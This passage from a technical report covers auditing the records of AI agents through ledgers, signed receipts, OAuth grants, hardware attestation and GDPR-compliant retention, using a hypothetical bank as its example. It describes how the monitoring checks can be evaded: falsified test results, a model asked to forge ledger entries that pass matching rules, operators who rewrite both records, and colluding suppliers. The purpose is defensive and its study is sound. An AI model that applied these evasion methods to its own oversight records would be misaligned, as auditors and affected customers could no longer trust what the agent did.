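| The other two harnesses, added later under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The exemptions cover text that a harness legitimately writes without sending it to the model. Dai and colleagues wrote some of them only after seeing the records in the first test, so the single false alarm there makes the method look better than it is. Most of the 37 had the same harmless cause. A run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic doesn't contain it. An operator who introduces such checks should expect to adjust them similarly for each log format.

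The second test is more convincing because Dai and colleagues committed every rule, including the exemptions, before the first run. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, they also compared each of 199 clean records from the first two tests with the ledger of a different run, and the reverse check flagged all of them. In the third test, the planned script could not read one harness's database properly, and the figure of 52 includes a correction for this.

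One of the two alterations missed in the second test changed "failed" to "passed" in the last tool output of a run. This is a serious miss because people often argue about the final test result. The other half of the ledger would have helped, because it records the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed.

Exit codes also exposed false results that a harness passed to both the model and the log. Dai and colleagues made a harness replace a failed test result with a pass before it reached the model, so the ledger of model traffic contained the same false result as the log. The exit code revealed the substitution in all 11 runs where it occurred, and raised no alarm in 14 runs without falsified results. For an operator, the lesson is to have a second writer where the action takes effect as well as next to the model.

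Finally, they gave a model the matching rules and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed. The other 35 copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all of them passed, because the rules only required the ledger to contain that sentence. A stricter rule lets each item in the ledger match only one item in the record. After a one-line repair, it caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. The hypothetical bank should likewise match each answer from the screening company to only one log entry. Otherwise, a copy of one customer's "no match" could make it look as if another customer had been screened.

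### Tool calls that the harness dropped

The checks also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used programming harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call includes an argument it doesn't accept.

Dai and colleagues noticed the gap when they ran their check on records they had not altered. In the 28 SWE-agent runs of the second test, the saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent (9%), affecting 19 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 had arrived together with other calls and 14 had an argument that SWE-agent rejects. The researchers could not explain the other two.

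SWE-agent refused these calls, so they probably changed nothing outside the harness, but an auditor may still need a record of them. If the agent in the constructed bank example had asked to open an account and screen the customer in the same reply, a harness like this would have refused both requests and then recorded only the orderly second attempt.

Such gaps were uncommon overall. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent. Nothing in the 33 records distinguished them from the rest.

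### How far the result carries

Dai and colleagues studied short programming tasks, which suit this method unusually well because nearly everything the agent does happens on one machine that the researchers control. An agent at a bank also acts through other companies' systems, where the operator can see the request and the reply but not what happens in between. The study also covered only five harnesses and one operator.

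These checks assume that this operator is honest. An operator who rewrote both the log and the ledger would escape detection unless someone else held a copy. In the second test, the model company held copies of all 708 calls, and they matched the ledger exactly. But Dai and colleagues collected those copies within 24 hours. For the two harnesses in the third test, which receive the model's replies piece by piece, the company returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls (73%), though all of these matched too. An operator who wants this protection has to arrange it in advance, and zero-retention terms would normally rule it out.

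Recording the model traffic added only about a millisecond per call. The ledger needs little more space than the logs it checks, although the researchers' version took up nearly three times as much because it kept every intermediate copy of some files. For a bank or a clinic, the larger burden is likely to be keeping a second store of personal data. Zhao suggests that the second record keep only the fields the decision rule needs, which for a sanctions screening would be far less than the whole conversation with the model.

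### Who has a reason to keep the second record

The most dependable second writers keep records for their own purposes. The screening company in the bank example needs its log to send invoices and to defend itself if a sanctioned customer gets an account. The bank's accounts department needs the core ledger to know which money belongs to whom, and neither would stop recording because the agent team found it inconvenient.

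Most tool owners have no such reason to produce signed receipts for an agent's owner. Figuera acknowledges this and puts adoption of the proposed receipts in 2026 at zero. Regulators could require receipts, payment systems could pay only services that issue them, or customers could pay more for services that do. Figuera hopes the AI Act's logging duties will help bring about a legal requirement, but those duties fall on providers and deployers, not on every service an agent calls, so lawmakers would have to add a new one. Linking receipts to payment seems more promising where an agent buys something, because the seller already has to prove what it delivered. Until such receipts are common, a large customer will probably get further by requiring the log it needs in the contract.

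A second writer can also collude with the operator. The bank pays the screening company, which might agree to add two missing screenings after the supervisor starts asking questions. If the company had been sending the supervisor daily checkpoints of its log, the supervisor could detect March entries added in April. Checkpoints would not help if the company had agreed to record false screenings from the start. To counter collusion, Figuera proposes using several services. A real action often leaves a trace with more than one of them, so a false record requires all of them to cooperate. A payment, for instance, normally leaves a record at both the sender's and the recipient's bank.

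A set of genuine receipts can look complete when it isn't. If an agent's actions produced twenty receipts and the public log returns only ten, all ten still pass every cryptographic test. Figuera describes three remedies. The log can sign a statement that its answer is complete, the agent's owner can download the entire log and search it, or services can send their receipts to several independent logs.

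### Shared accounts and actions without a trace

Two accurate records are of limited use if nothing links their entries. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes this problem for attacks by agents. The victim can see what the agent did but not which session it came from. The model company has detailed logs for each customer but no efficient way to find the right session. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in roughly this position in July 2026. Within a business relationship, the operator and the tool owner can easily solve this by agreeing on a reference number to include in every request, just as the bank's queries to the screening company include a customer number.

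Shared logins also weaken the comparison. If employees of the constructed bank could use the agent's login, an extra account in the ledger would not show that the harness's log was incomplete, because an employee might have opened it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that an agent using an employee's credentials looks like that employee in every later log. The comparison may therefore leave out the agent's actions.

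If an agent works for several people, giving it its own login does not show whose task it was doing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions organisations that fail to record this. Such gaps seem widespread. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites, only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments.

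An agent that calls no outside service produces no receipts, and Figuera notes that its owner then can't tell whether it was idle or acted by a route that nobody records. One tentative idea is to have selected services send signals at fixed intervals during a session, so that a missing signal would be suspicious, but an operator could block those signals too. Stopping the agent from using unrecorded routes is more practical. In the second test by Dai and colleagues, the harness could reach the outside world only through the recorder.

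The identity check at the hypothetical bank is an action of this kind, because the agent itself compares the photo with the passport. A recorder between the harness and the model would have helped the man who complained, because it would show whether his passport image was sent to the model. If it wasn't, the agent can't have compared it with anything, and the entry "identity check passed" is false. If it was, the recorder would also have the model's reply, but the record wouldn't show whether the comparison was any good. The man would still have to trust whoever ran the recorder, so the bank should have it send checkpoints to an outsider from the first day.

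## Prove who authorised the action and which model took it

A complete record can still be wrong about who allowed an action and which model proposed it. In the constructed bank's sample log entry, employee 417 approved a €500 overdraft for customer C-20931, and the model was model-a-2028-01. The harness wrote both details, so a supervisor who doubts the harness needs evidence for them from another source.

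### Follow the grant from the employee to the ledger

OAuth 2.0, the standard that apps use to request access to data such as your calendar, already provides a way to record permission outside the agent. An authorisation server checks who the user is, gets their approval, and issues a grant. The agent receives the grant as an access token, a short piece of data that the server either signs or confirms on request.

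Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, apply OAuth and related standards to agents. The authors work for OpenAI, AWS, Okta and three other companies. Under their approach, the hypothetical bank could handle the overdraft like this:

1. The harness asks the authorisation server for permission to open a current account for C-20931 with a €500 overdraft.
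2. The server sends the request to employee 417's phone. The employee signs in, preferably with a passkey, and approves it.
3. The server logs the approval as grant g-6120. The harness proves its own identity with a separate key and receives a token that names the agent, the employee, the permitted action and the system that may accept the token.
4. The harness sends the token to the core ledger along with its request.
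5. The ledger checks the token, compares the request with the grant, opens the account and stores the grant number.

The model must never see the keys or tokens, because an attacker could trick it into revealing them.

A click on "confirm" in the agent's own window is weaker evidence because the harness displays the question, records the answer and makes the request. A faulty harness could display €500 and request €5,000. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require the harness to obtain a grant from the server before acting on a click, and the lack of such a grant decided the case of the email to the press address.

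Zhao's two-histories argument also applies here, because the harness could log the same click whether or not the employee had approved the overdraft.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, explains that the agent can supply the text that the user sees. The bank should therefore have the server compose the phone message in step 2 from the customer number and the amount in the request. Otherwise the employee may approve the agent's description of the request rather than the request itself.

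### What the AIMS draft records, and the amount it leaves out

In September 2026, WIMSE, the IETF working group on software identity, adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS). Zhao cites the first version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims-00. Adoption gives AIMS more standing than an individual proposal, but AIMS is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

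AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. For the constructed overdraft, they might look like this:

| Required field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent's verified identifier | agent-onboarding-02 |
| User or system it acted for | employee-417 |
| Tool or resource | Core ledger |
| Action requested, and the decision | open_account, allowed |
| Time and a reference that links related entries | 09:41:07, r-7719 |
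| State of the software, or risk level, that influenced the decision | No warnings |
| Any withdrawal of access, and its cause | None |

This record would be the same whether the overdraft was €500 or €50,000. As Zhao points out, the required fields leave out the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. The bank should add the amount and the customer number to both the grant and the audit record.

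AIMS's predecessor offers a partial remedy, called transaction tokens. When a request passes through several programs inside the bank, the first can exchange the access token for one tied to a single transaction, including its amount. Later programs then can't raise €500 to €5,000. But if the harness requested €5,000 at the start, the transaction token will carry €5,000, so it doesn't replace an approval that includes the amount.

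One individual draft at the IETF goes further by defining a signed record tied to the exact bytes of the authorised request, and a second record of what the software actually sent, so that an auditor could compare the two. Another proposal, the OpenID Foundation's *coaz* (2026), describes how a gateway can pass a tool call's arguments to the service that decides whether to allow it. In September 2026, engineers on an IETF mailing list were still discussing how to tie authorised calls to their arguments, so a bank that needs this soon will have to build it itself.

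There is also disagreement about whether AIMS is right to treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program with its own identifier. According to the minutes of a July 2026 IETF meeting, most speakers supported the work, but one objected that it conflates definitions and another doubted that every agent is a workload. The bank might run 50 copies of its agent at once, or replace the model inside one copy, and the program's identifier wouldn't necessarily show an auditor that it had done so.

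### When one agent hands work to another

Authenticated delegation lets a service check that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tokens for this. The first identifies the user, the second identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token, refers to both and sets out the delegation's limits and expiry date.

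In their design, the user signs the delegation token. This could matter to a customer who distrusts the bank, because in the five steps above an administrator of the authorisation server might be able to forge an approval by employee 417. Forging one is much harder if only the employee's own device holds the signing key, but this advantage largely disappears if the bank manages the device and can use the key remotely.

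South and colleagues also warn against relying on permissions written in plain language. A user may write "don't touch financial folders", but two programs could apply that to different folders. The researchers suggest that a language model translate the sentence into exact rules, which the user then reviews. An operator should keep both the sentence and the rules, because the software enforced the rules.

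Suppose the hypothetical bank's agent asks a second agent to work out the overdraft limit, and the second asks a third to fetch the applicant's payment history. If all three use the first agent's credentials, the payment database cannot distinguish between them. A speaker at the July meeting described this problem with sub-agents.

The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) lets an agent swap its token for a new one to give to the next agent. The new token can list the earlier agents in a nested field, but Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that this list is for information only. The standard has no rules for preserving or checking the path. They propose six ways to do so, which disclose the whole chain, part of it or just the current agent. Hiding the chain protects a company's internal arrangements,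 but an auditor would then need another record to recover it.

Permissions should also narrow at each step. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, requires a service to check the whole chain of delegation and forbids an agent from passing on more authority than it has. The agent that fetches the payment history could read one customer's payments but not open accounts.

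*Identity Management for Agentic AI* compares two ways for an agent to pass narrower permissions to another agent. The first agent can ask the authorisation server for a narrower token, which takes time but leaves a central record. Some newer token formats let the agent narrow the token itself without contacting the server. This is faster, but the server has no record of the handover, and nobody has a reliable way to withdraw tokens further down the chain. For overdrafts, the central record seems worth the delay.

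Shared accounts weaken grants as well as log comparisons. If five employees know the password for "onboarding-team", a valid grant proves only that someone with the password approved the overdraft. Agents that operate a website through an employee's browser session bypass the tokens, so the bank should keep its agent out of employees' sessions for any action it may have to prove.

Asking for approval too often also weakens the evidence. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that approval by phone can keep up with autonomous agents, and South and colleagues warn that tired users approve requests without reading them. Zhao proposes approving a defined batch at once, as the policy in the email case allows. That is less convincing for 40 overdrafts, because each depends on a different person's finances.

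### Ask the model company to sign for the version

The agent's credential would still be valid if someone replaced model-a-2028-01 with a cheaper model. Otsuka and colleagues write that such a credential authenticates the container, not the content. A model card, a developer's written description of a model, doesn't prove which model is running either.

The simplest remedy is a signed receipt from the model company, much like the one the clinic could require from its transcription service:

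1. The company hashes the prompt it received and the reply it produced.
2. It adds the exact model version and the time, signs the result and returns it with the reply.
3. The harness stores the receipt with its log entry.
4. An auditor hashes the logged prompt and reply, compares the hashes with the receipt and checks the signature.

The receipt proves that the company attributed this reply to this model version. It should add about as little overhead as Figuera's tool receipts, which involve similar work, and it is compatible with zero-retention terms.

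The auditor has to trust the company that signs the receipt, which could put the wrong version on it by mistake or serve a compressed copy of the model under the same name. The receipt must also give the exact version, because a general name such as "model-a" may refer to a different model next month. If the bank runs the model itself, the receipt comes from the bank and isn't independent evidence.

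### Use hardware to show what was running

Attestation replaces some of that trust in the company with trust in a chip. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. As the machine starts, the chip hashes the software that it loads into a protected area.
2. That software hashes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and creates a signing key.
3. A verifier sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
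4. The chip signs the random number, the hashes and the new public key. Its own key traces back to the manufacturer.
5. The verifier compares the hashes with those of the approved software and model.
6. The software signs each reply, along with a hash of the prompt, using the key from step 2.

Without step 6, attestation shows that the right model was on the machine but not that that model wrote this reply. The comparison in step 5 also needs a trustworthy list of approved hashes.

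Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that switching on the protected mode of Nvidia H100 chips reduced throughput by only 4% to 8%, and by less with larger workloads.

Security is the bigger concern. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in protected hardware, and some attacks require only physical access to the machine, which its owner always has. At the July meeting of the IETF group, one participant warned of many known high-severity vulnerabilities and said that the evidence must be tied to the session that uses it. AIMS's predecessor leaves hardware evidence optional.

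For the constructed bank, it may be better to attest the harness than the model. If the bank's supervisor has reviewed the harness's code and knows its hash, attestation can show that the reviewed version was running, including the part that writes the log. This makes a deliberately altered harness much harder to hide. But attestation doesn't remove faults from the approved version. SWE-agent would have passed such a check while dropping tool calls.

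### Run the model again

An auditor who has the weights can run the same model on the same input and compare the results. The bank would have to keep the full prompt, the reply, the model version and the settings, including any random seed.

Exact matches can be hard to get. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different replies. This happened mainly because servers process requests in groups of varying size, which changes how the numbers are rounded. After they rewrote the relevant calculations, all 1,000 replies were identical, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26.

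Another option is to tolerate small differences. In *TOPLOC* (2025), Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues store a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens of output. The auditor runs the finished text through the model, which is faster than generating it again, and checks that the values are close enough to the fingerprint. The method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in their tests, but a tolerance for rounding could still let a very slight change to the model through.

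Re-running suits open models best, because few companies will give an auditor the weights of a commercial model. If the company does the re-run itself, the auditor must still trust the company, and the company may have retired that version by then.

If a customer suspects discrimination, however, re-running can test for it, which the other methods can't. The auditor changes only the applicant's name or birthplace and checks whether the limit changes. Because replies vary, the auditor has to run each version many times.

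### Prove the computation without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify a computation without seeing all of its inputs. Applied to a model, it would work as follows:

1. The model company publishes a commitment to its weights, a fingerprint that it can't later match to different weights.
2. It translates the model's calculations into a large set of equations.
3. For a given prompt and reply, it computes a proof that the committed weights satisfy those equations.
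4. The auditor checks the proof, which takes far less work than running the model, and never sees the weights.

The auditor has to trust only the mathematics and the software that produced the equations, not the company's staff or hardware. An error in that software could let a false proof pass. The equations also usually use rounded numbers, so they may describe a slightly different model from the one customers use.

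The limitation of this method is speed. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) produced a proof for GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has only about 0.1 billion parameters. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are much larger still. These proofs are more likely to be useful to a bank if a small, conventional credit-scoring model calculates the overdraft limit and the agent only calls that model as a tool.

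### Check one overdraft decision

Suppose that the supervisor of the hypothetical bank picks the account of customer C-20931 for a closer look. Different questions call for different evidence:

| Claim | Best evidence | Whom the supervisor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Employee 417 approved €500 before the account opened | Grant g-6120, with the amount, and the ledger's copy of its number | The bank's identity team and accounts department |
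| The onboarding agent made the request | The ledger's record of a token tied to the agent's own key | Whoever controls that key |
| Model-a-2028-01 proposed €500 from this applicant's figures | A signed receipt covering the prompt and reply | The model company |
| The approved harness was running | Attestation of the bank's server | The chip maker, and whoever can reach the machine |
| The applicant's birthplace did not affect the limit | Repeated runs with only the birthplace changed | Whoever runs the model |

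The amount has to match in the model's reply, the grant and the ledger. If the reply contains €300 but the grant and the ledger both contain €500, the receipt is genuine but either the harness or the employee changed the figure, and the log should show which one did.

The prompt needs checking as well. If the harness gave the model a monthly income of €4,200 and the applicant's payslip shows €2,400, the receipt and the attestation will both pass. Even a zero-knowledge proof would confirm only that the model correctly processed the figure it was given.

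This evidence also wouldn't show that €500 was a sound decision. The model may have read the payslip correctly but overlooked that the applicant's job ends in June, and employee 417 may have overlooked it too. Zhao notes that neither a click nor a grant shows what the approver understood. The bank could ask the employee to enter the income and the contract's end date from the documents before the server issues the grant. An employee can still copy a date without thinking about it, but a wrong or missing date would give the supervisor something specific to ask about.

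For most banks, the sensible order is to put the amount in the grant first, have the ledger refuse any request that doesn't match, and then ask the model company for signed receipts. Attestation is worth adding if outsiders have reason to suspect that the bank altered its harness.

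## Keep the record without breaking privacy and retention rules

Each grant, receipt and stored prompt that helps the example bank prove what happened also adds to the personal data it holds. The sample log entry for customer C-20931 contains her name, date of birth and overdraft limit, and the prompt behind it may include her payslip. The GDPR requires the bank to collect only the personal data it needs and to delete that data when it no longer needs it. In some cases, the customer also has the right to have her data erased sooner. However, the bank cannot delete an old entry from a sealed log without breaking the seal.

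The closest official guidance is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2025), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Blockchains have the same problem in a more extreme form. The EDPB doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR, or the lifetime of the chain as a default retention period. Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, as the bank would, but the EDPB suggests the same measures could be useful there. The final version of July 2026 changed very little, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*.

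### Seal a salted hash and keep the data elsewhere

The simplest design keeps personal data in an ordinary database and puts only hashes of it in the sealed log. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the data. The log can still be verified because no entry has changed.

A plain hash gives too little protection. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, and a laptop can hash all of them and find the match in under a second. The bank adds a long random value, called a salt, to each piece of data before hashing it. It stores the salt with the data and later deletes both. Each field needs its own salt, because the bank would have to keep a single secret for the whole log until the last customer's data expired.

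If the harness hashes each field separately, the bank can also remove or disclose one field at a time. Here is part of the constructed screening entry, with made-up salts and hashes, shortened to four characters:

| Field | Value | Salt | Hash in the sealed log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Anna Example | 8f2c | a91b |
| Date of birth | 1990-05-02 | 03de | 5c70 |
| Result | No match | b7a4 | e218 |
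| Answer reference | SC-f3a9-88412 | 6610 | 0d3f |

The harness hashes the four hashes together to get the entry's hash. If the bank deletes the name, the date of birth and their salts, the hashes a91b and 5c70 stay in the log, so an auditor can still verify the entry and read the result. To show a supervisor only the result, the bank hands over "No match", its salt and the other three hashes. A Merkle proof then connects the entry to a checkpoint without revealing any other customer's data.

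After the deletion, nobody can use the bank's records to check whether the agent screened the right name. The customer could still check this if the bank had given her a copy of the entry with its salts and proof.

Salts matter even when only checkpoints leave the bank. In a quiet minute the harness may write only one entry. If that entry has no salt, an auditor with the checkpoints from before and after it could test guesses about its contents.

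A "perfectly hiding" cryptographic commitment hides data more thoroughly than a salted hash, which protects it only while the hash function remains secure. The commitment is consistent with every possible value, so no amount of computing power can reveal the right one. The EDPB considers such a commitment useless to anyone once the data and the secret value used to open it are gone. However, its protection against changes holds only against someone with limited computing power. That trade-off may be worthwhile on a public blockchain that nobody can take down, but a bank normally doesn't need perfect hiding for its own log.

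### Encrypt each customer's data and destroy the key

The bank can instead put encrypted personal data in the log, with a different key for each customer, and seal the encrypted text. Destroying a customer's key makes every copy of their data unreadable, including old backups and any copy an auditor holds. This is easier than finding and deleting them all, but the bank must be sure that no backup of the key survives. If a customer's data has several deletion dates, the bank also needs a separate key for each date, or it would have to keep all the data until the last one.

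Destroying the key leaves the encrypted text in the log, and the EDPB treats encrypted personal data as personal data. Much more remains than with a salted hash. Destroying the key protects the customer only if nobody has copied it and nobody later breaks the encryption, a risk that grows as the log ages.

The EDPB's advice on these methods is not entirely consistent. It presents encryption and salted hashes as ways to reduce risk, but later advises against recording personal data on a blockchain in either form, because erasure requests are so hard to fulfil. The bank could reasonably read this as advice to keep salted hashes in its own log, which it can eventually delete, and send only checkpoints to outsiders. If it wants to write the checkpoints to a public blockchain, it should document why it needs one.

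Both methods also leave entry numbers and times in the log. In its consultation report, the EDPB (2026) describes a new footnote explaining that such metadata can be personal data if it helps identify someone. For example, an entry from 09:41:07 is easy to connect to customer C-20931 as long as the core ledger shows that her account opened one second later.

### When a hash is still personal data

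A salted hash can be personal data for the bank but not for the company that timestamps it. This follows from a judgment of 4 September 2025, summarised in the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025). In that case, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without telling the commenters that Deloitte would receive them.

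The court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may be unable to identify anyone from it. The agency still had to tell people that their data would go to Deloitte, because that duty depends on whether the agency could identify them when it collected the data.

The hashes in the hypothetical bank's log are therefore personal data for the bank as long as it holds the salts. If it sends customers' entries to an outside firm, it should list that firm in its privacy notice, even if the firm can't tell whose entries they are.

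The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that applies the judgment, makes it difficult for many recipients to treat such entries as anonymous:

- A company that stores the log on the bank's instructions has to treat the entries as personal data if they are personal data for the bank.
- If the law gives a recipient access to the missing information, the EDPB assumes that the recipient is likely to use it. This probably covers an auditor with a legal right to see the customer files.
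- A contract that forbids the recipient to identify customers counts for less than a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it.

A timestamp service that receives only a checkpoint over salted entries has no realistic way to identify anyone. In a plain-language summary, the EDPB (2025) states that once the original data is gone, the proof alone can't identify anyone. The full guidelines add the conditions that the salt is good and hasn't leaked, and that the hash function hasn't been broken.

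The consultation on the anonymisation draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026). The GDPR may also change. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed on their position on proposed amendments. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they want to keep the present definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), so the existing definition applies for now.

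### A retention schedule for one account

Suppose the example bank's agent opens an account for customer C-20931 on 14 March 2028, and she closes it on 30 June 2030. The next day she asks the bank to erase everything it has about her. The schedule assumes that the AI Act's logging duties cover the agent and that national law gives her three years after closing the account to bring a claim about the overdraft.

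| Fields | Rule that decides | Answer to her request | Deletion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, date of birth, passport copy, screening answer | EU anti-money-laundering rules: five years after the relationship ends | Refuse | 30 June 2035 |
| Employee's approval and its times | The same rules, as a record of the decision to accept her | Refuse | 30 June 2035 |
| Income, payment history, overdraft limit, model version | AI Act until at least 14 September 2028, then financial law and possible claims | Refuse while she could still bring a claim | 30 June 2033 |
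| Rest of her chat with the agent | AI Act's six-month minimum, if the chat is part of the system's log | Nothing left to erase | 14 September 2028 |
| Agent's note that she is looking for a house | No duty to keep it | Erase | July 2030 |
| Entry numbers, times and hashes | GDPR, for as long as someone can link them to her | Keep with the fields they protect | 30 June 2035, when the bank removes the link |

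The bank can refuse part of the request because the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply to data the bank must keep by law or needs for legal claims. The claims exception is the weaker of the two. A bank that relies on it should be able to explain what claim it has in mind and why it needs each field.

The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period affects this schedule least, and it doesn't permit the bank to keep the data for longer than it needs. Financial law decides how long a bank keeps these logs, so the bank has to check which financial rules apply to the overdraft figures before it settles on 2033.

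The bank normally has to delete the customer-check data when the five years end, but other rules, such as tax law, may require it to keep parts of the core ledger for longer. Someone could then still link the hashes to her after 2035 unless the bank also removes the customer number and exact times that connect the two records.

The bank's reply to her should list what it has erased, what it is keeping and until when. It must not mention any money-laundering assessment.

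The five years start when each customer leaves, so deleting each month's log after a fixed time wouldn't work. An account opened on the same day in 2028 may stay open until 2048, and the bank would then have to keep its records until 2053. The same dates have to apply to backups and to the bank's suppliers. If the screening company deletes its queries two years early, nobody can match them with the bank's log during those two years.

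### Record every deletion

A missing value looks the same whether the bank deleted it to protect a customer or to hide a mistake. The bank should therefore add a sealed entry for each deletion, naming the deleted field, the date and the rule that required the deletion, but including no personal data. It should also give its auditor the retention schedule in advance. If a passport copy from March 2028 disappeared in January 2029 while the account was still open, the auditor would know that the schedule didn't require its deletion.

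A customer can have her file corrected if the agent sent the screening company the wrong name, "Ana Example", but the log is still right about what the agent sent. The EDPB accepts that in some cases a later entry can correct an earlier one that stays in the chain. An auditor needs both entries, because the first may explain why the screening found no match.

### When a court stops the deletion

In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT data that it would otherwise have deleted. *The New York Times* and other news publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. OpenAI's formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), quotes the order to "preserve and segregate all output log data". OpenAI argued that the order broke its commitment to let hundreds of millions of users decide whether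 it kept their conversations. The court had already refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025).

The duty ended after about four and a half months, when the parties reached an agreement. Its terms are in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI no longer had to save new data from 26 September 2025, with two qualifications:

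- It had to keep what it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.
- It had to go on saving output from accounts linked to a list of website domains that the publishers had identified, wherever the users were.

The order gives no reason for the European exception, though data-protection law is the obvious explanation. In March 2026 the court told OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts. The court postponed its decision on the publishers' request for sanctions (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

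An operator therefore can't promise unconditionally that it will delete the data it stores. Its contracts should make an exception for court orders and require suppliers to tell it about them. Its software must be able to pause deletion for particular customers, dates and fields, and resume it when the order ends. If the hypothetical bank has a separate key for each customer, it can preserve one man's records while still destroying other customers' keys on schedule.

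As soon as the man complains that nobody checked his identity, the bank should pause deletion and preserve the log entries, the screening company's answers and anything the model company still has, without waiting for an order. In the United States, a party that should have expected a lawsuit can face sanctions for losing electronic evidence, and the OpenAI agreement expressly left that rule in place. A European bank that receives an American order would need a different legal ground for keeping the data, because only EU or national law can create a "legal obligation" under the GDPR.

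### Restrict who can read the log

A detailed log can reveal trade secrets, such as the agent's instructions or the income below which the bank refuses an overdraft. EU law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so the bank should agree on confidentiality before it hands anything over. It can put a salted hash of the instructions in each entry and show the text only to the supervisor, who can then check that it matches the instructions the harness recorded. A vendor could use the same method to show its prompts to an examiner while hiding them from competitors.

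A court may refuse a request for logs, but companies shouldn't rely on that. In September 2025 the New York court denied OpenAI and Microsoft access to user logs from ChatExplorer, an AI tool that *The New York Times* uses internally. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025) reports that the court found the logs neither relevant nor proportional to the needs of the case. If an agent's own actions were in dispute, its logs would be much harder to withhold on that ground.

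The log also monitors the bank's staff. The EDPB gives the example of a taxi company that collects location data to plan routes, but the data also shows when drivers take a break. Similarly, a record that employee 417 had a file open for 24 seconds could help prove human oversight, but a manager could also use it to rank employees by speed. Under the AI Act, an employer must inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. The bank should also decide in writing who may see individual times and for what purpose. If employees expect a ranking, some will leave files open while they do something else, which makes the times unreliable as evidence of oversight.

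A store that combines passports, incomes and the bank's fraud checks would attract thieves. The bank should keep the passport copy in the customer file and put only a reference and a salted hash in the log. The harness should remove access tokens before it saves a request, because a thief could use any that are still valid. The salts should be on a different system from the sealed log, with different administrators. If someone steals the salts, the bank has to reassess whether outsiders can identify customers from entries it had treated as anonymous, and decide whether it must notify the regulator and the customers.

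## Check what current products record

Many logging products leave out sensitive content unless the operator switches it on. This protects privacy, but the missing fields are often the ones that would settle a dispute. An operator in late 2026 can choose from four classes of product:

| Class | Who writes the record | Who can change or delete it | What is missing by default | How long it lasts | Can a customer verify it alone? |
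|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing tools | Code in the harness | Whoever runs the storage | Prompts, answers, tool arguments and results | As long as the operator's storage keeps it | Only against another record |
| AI suppliers' logs | The supplier | The supplier, and sometimes the operator | Often the text of prompts and answers | 30 days at OpenAI, 180 at Microsoft | Only against another record |
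| Gateways | The gateway | Whoever runs the gateway | Actions that take another route | Depends on the plan | Only against another record |
| Sealed logs | A recorder in the harness, or a vendor's service | Whoever holds the log, until an outsider has a checkpoint | Raw arguments, in Halo-record | Depends on the operator or the plan | Yes for later changes, if an outsider holds checkpoints |

### Tracing tools

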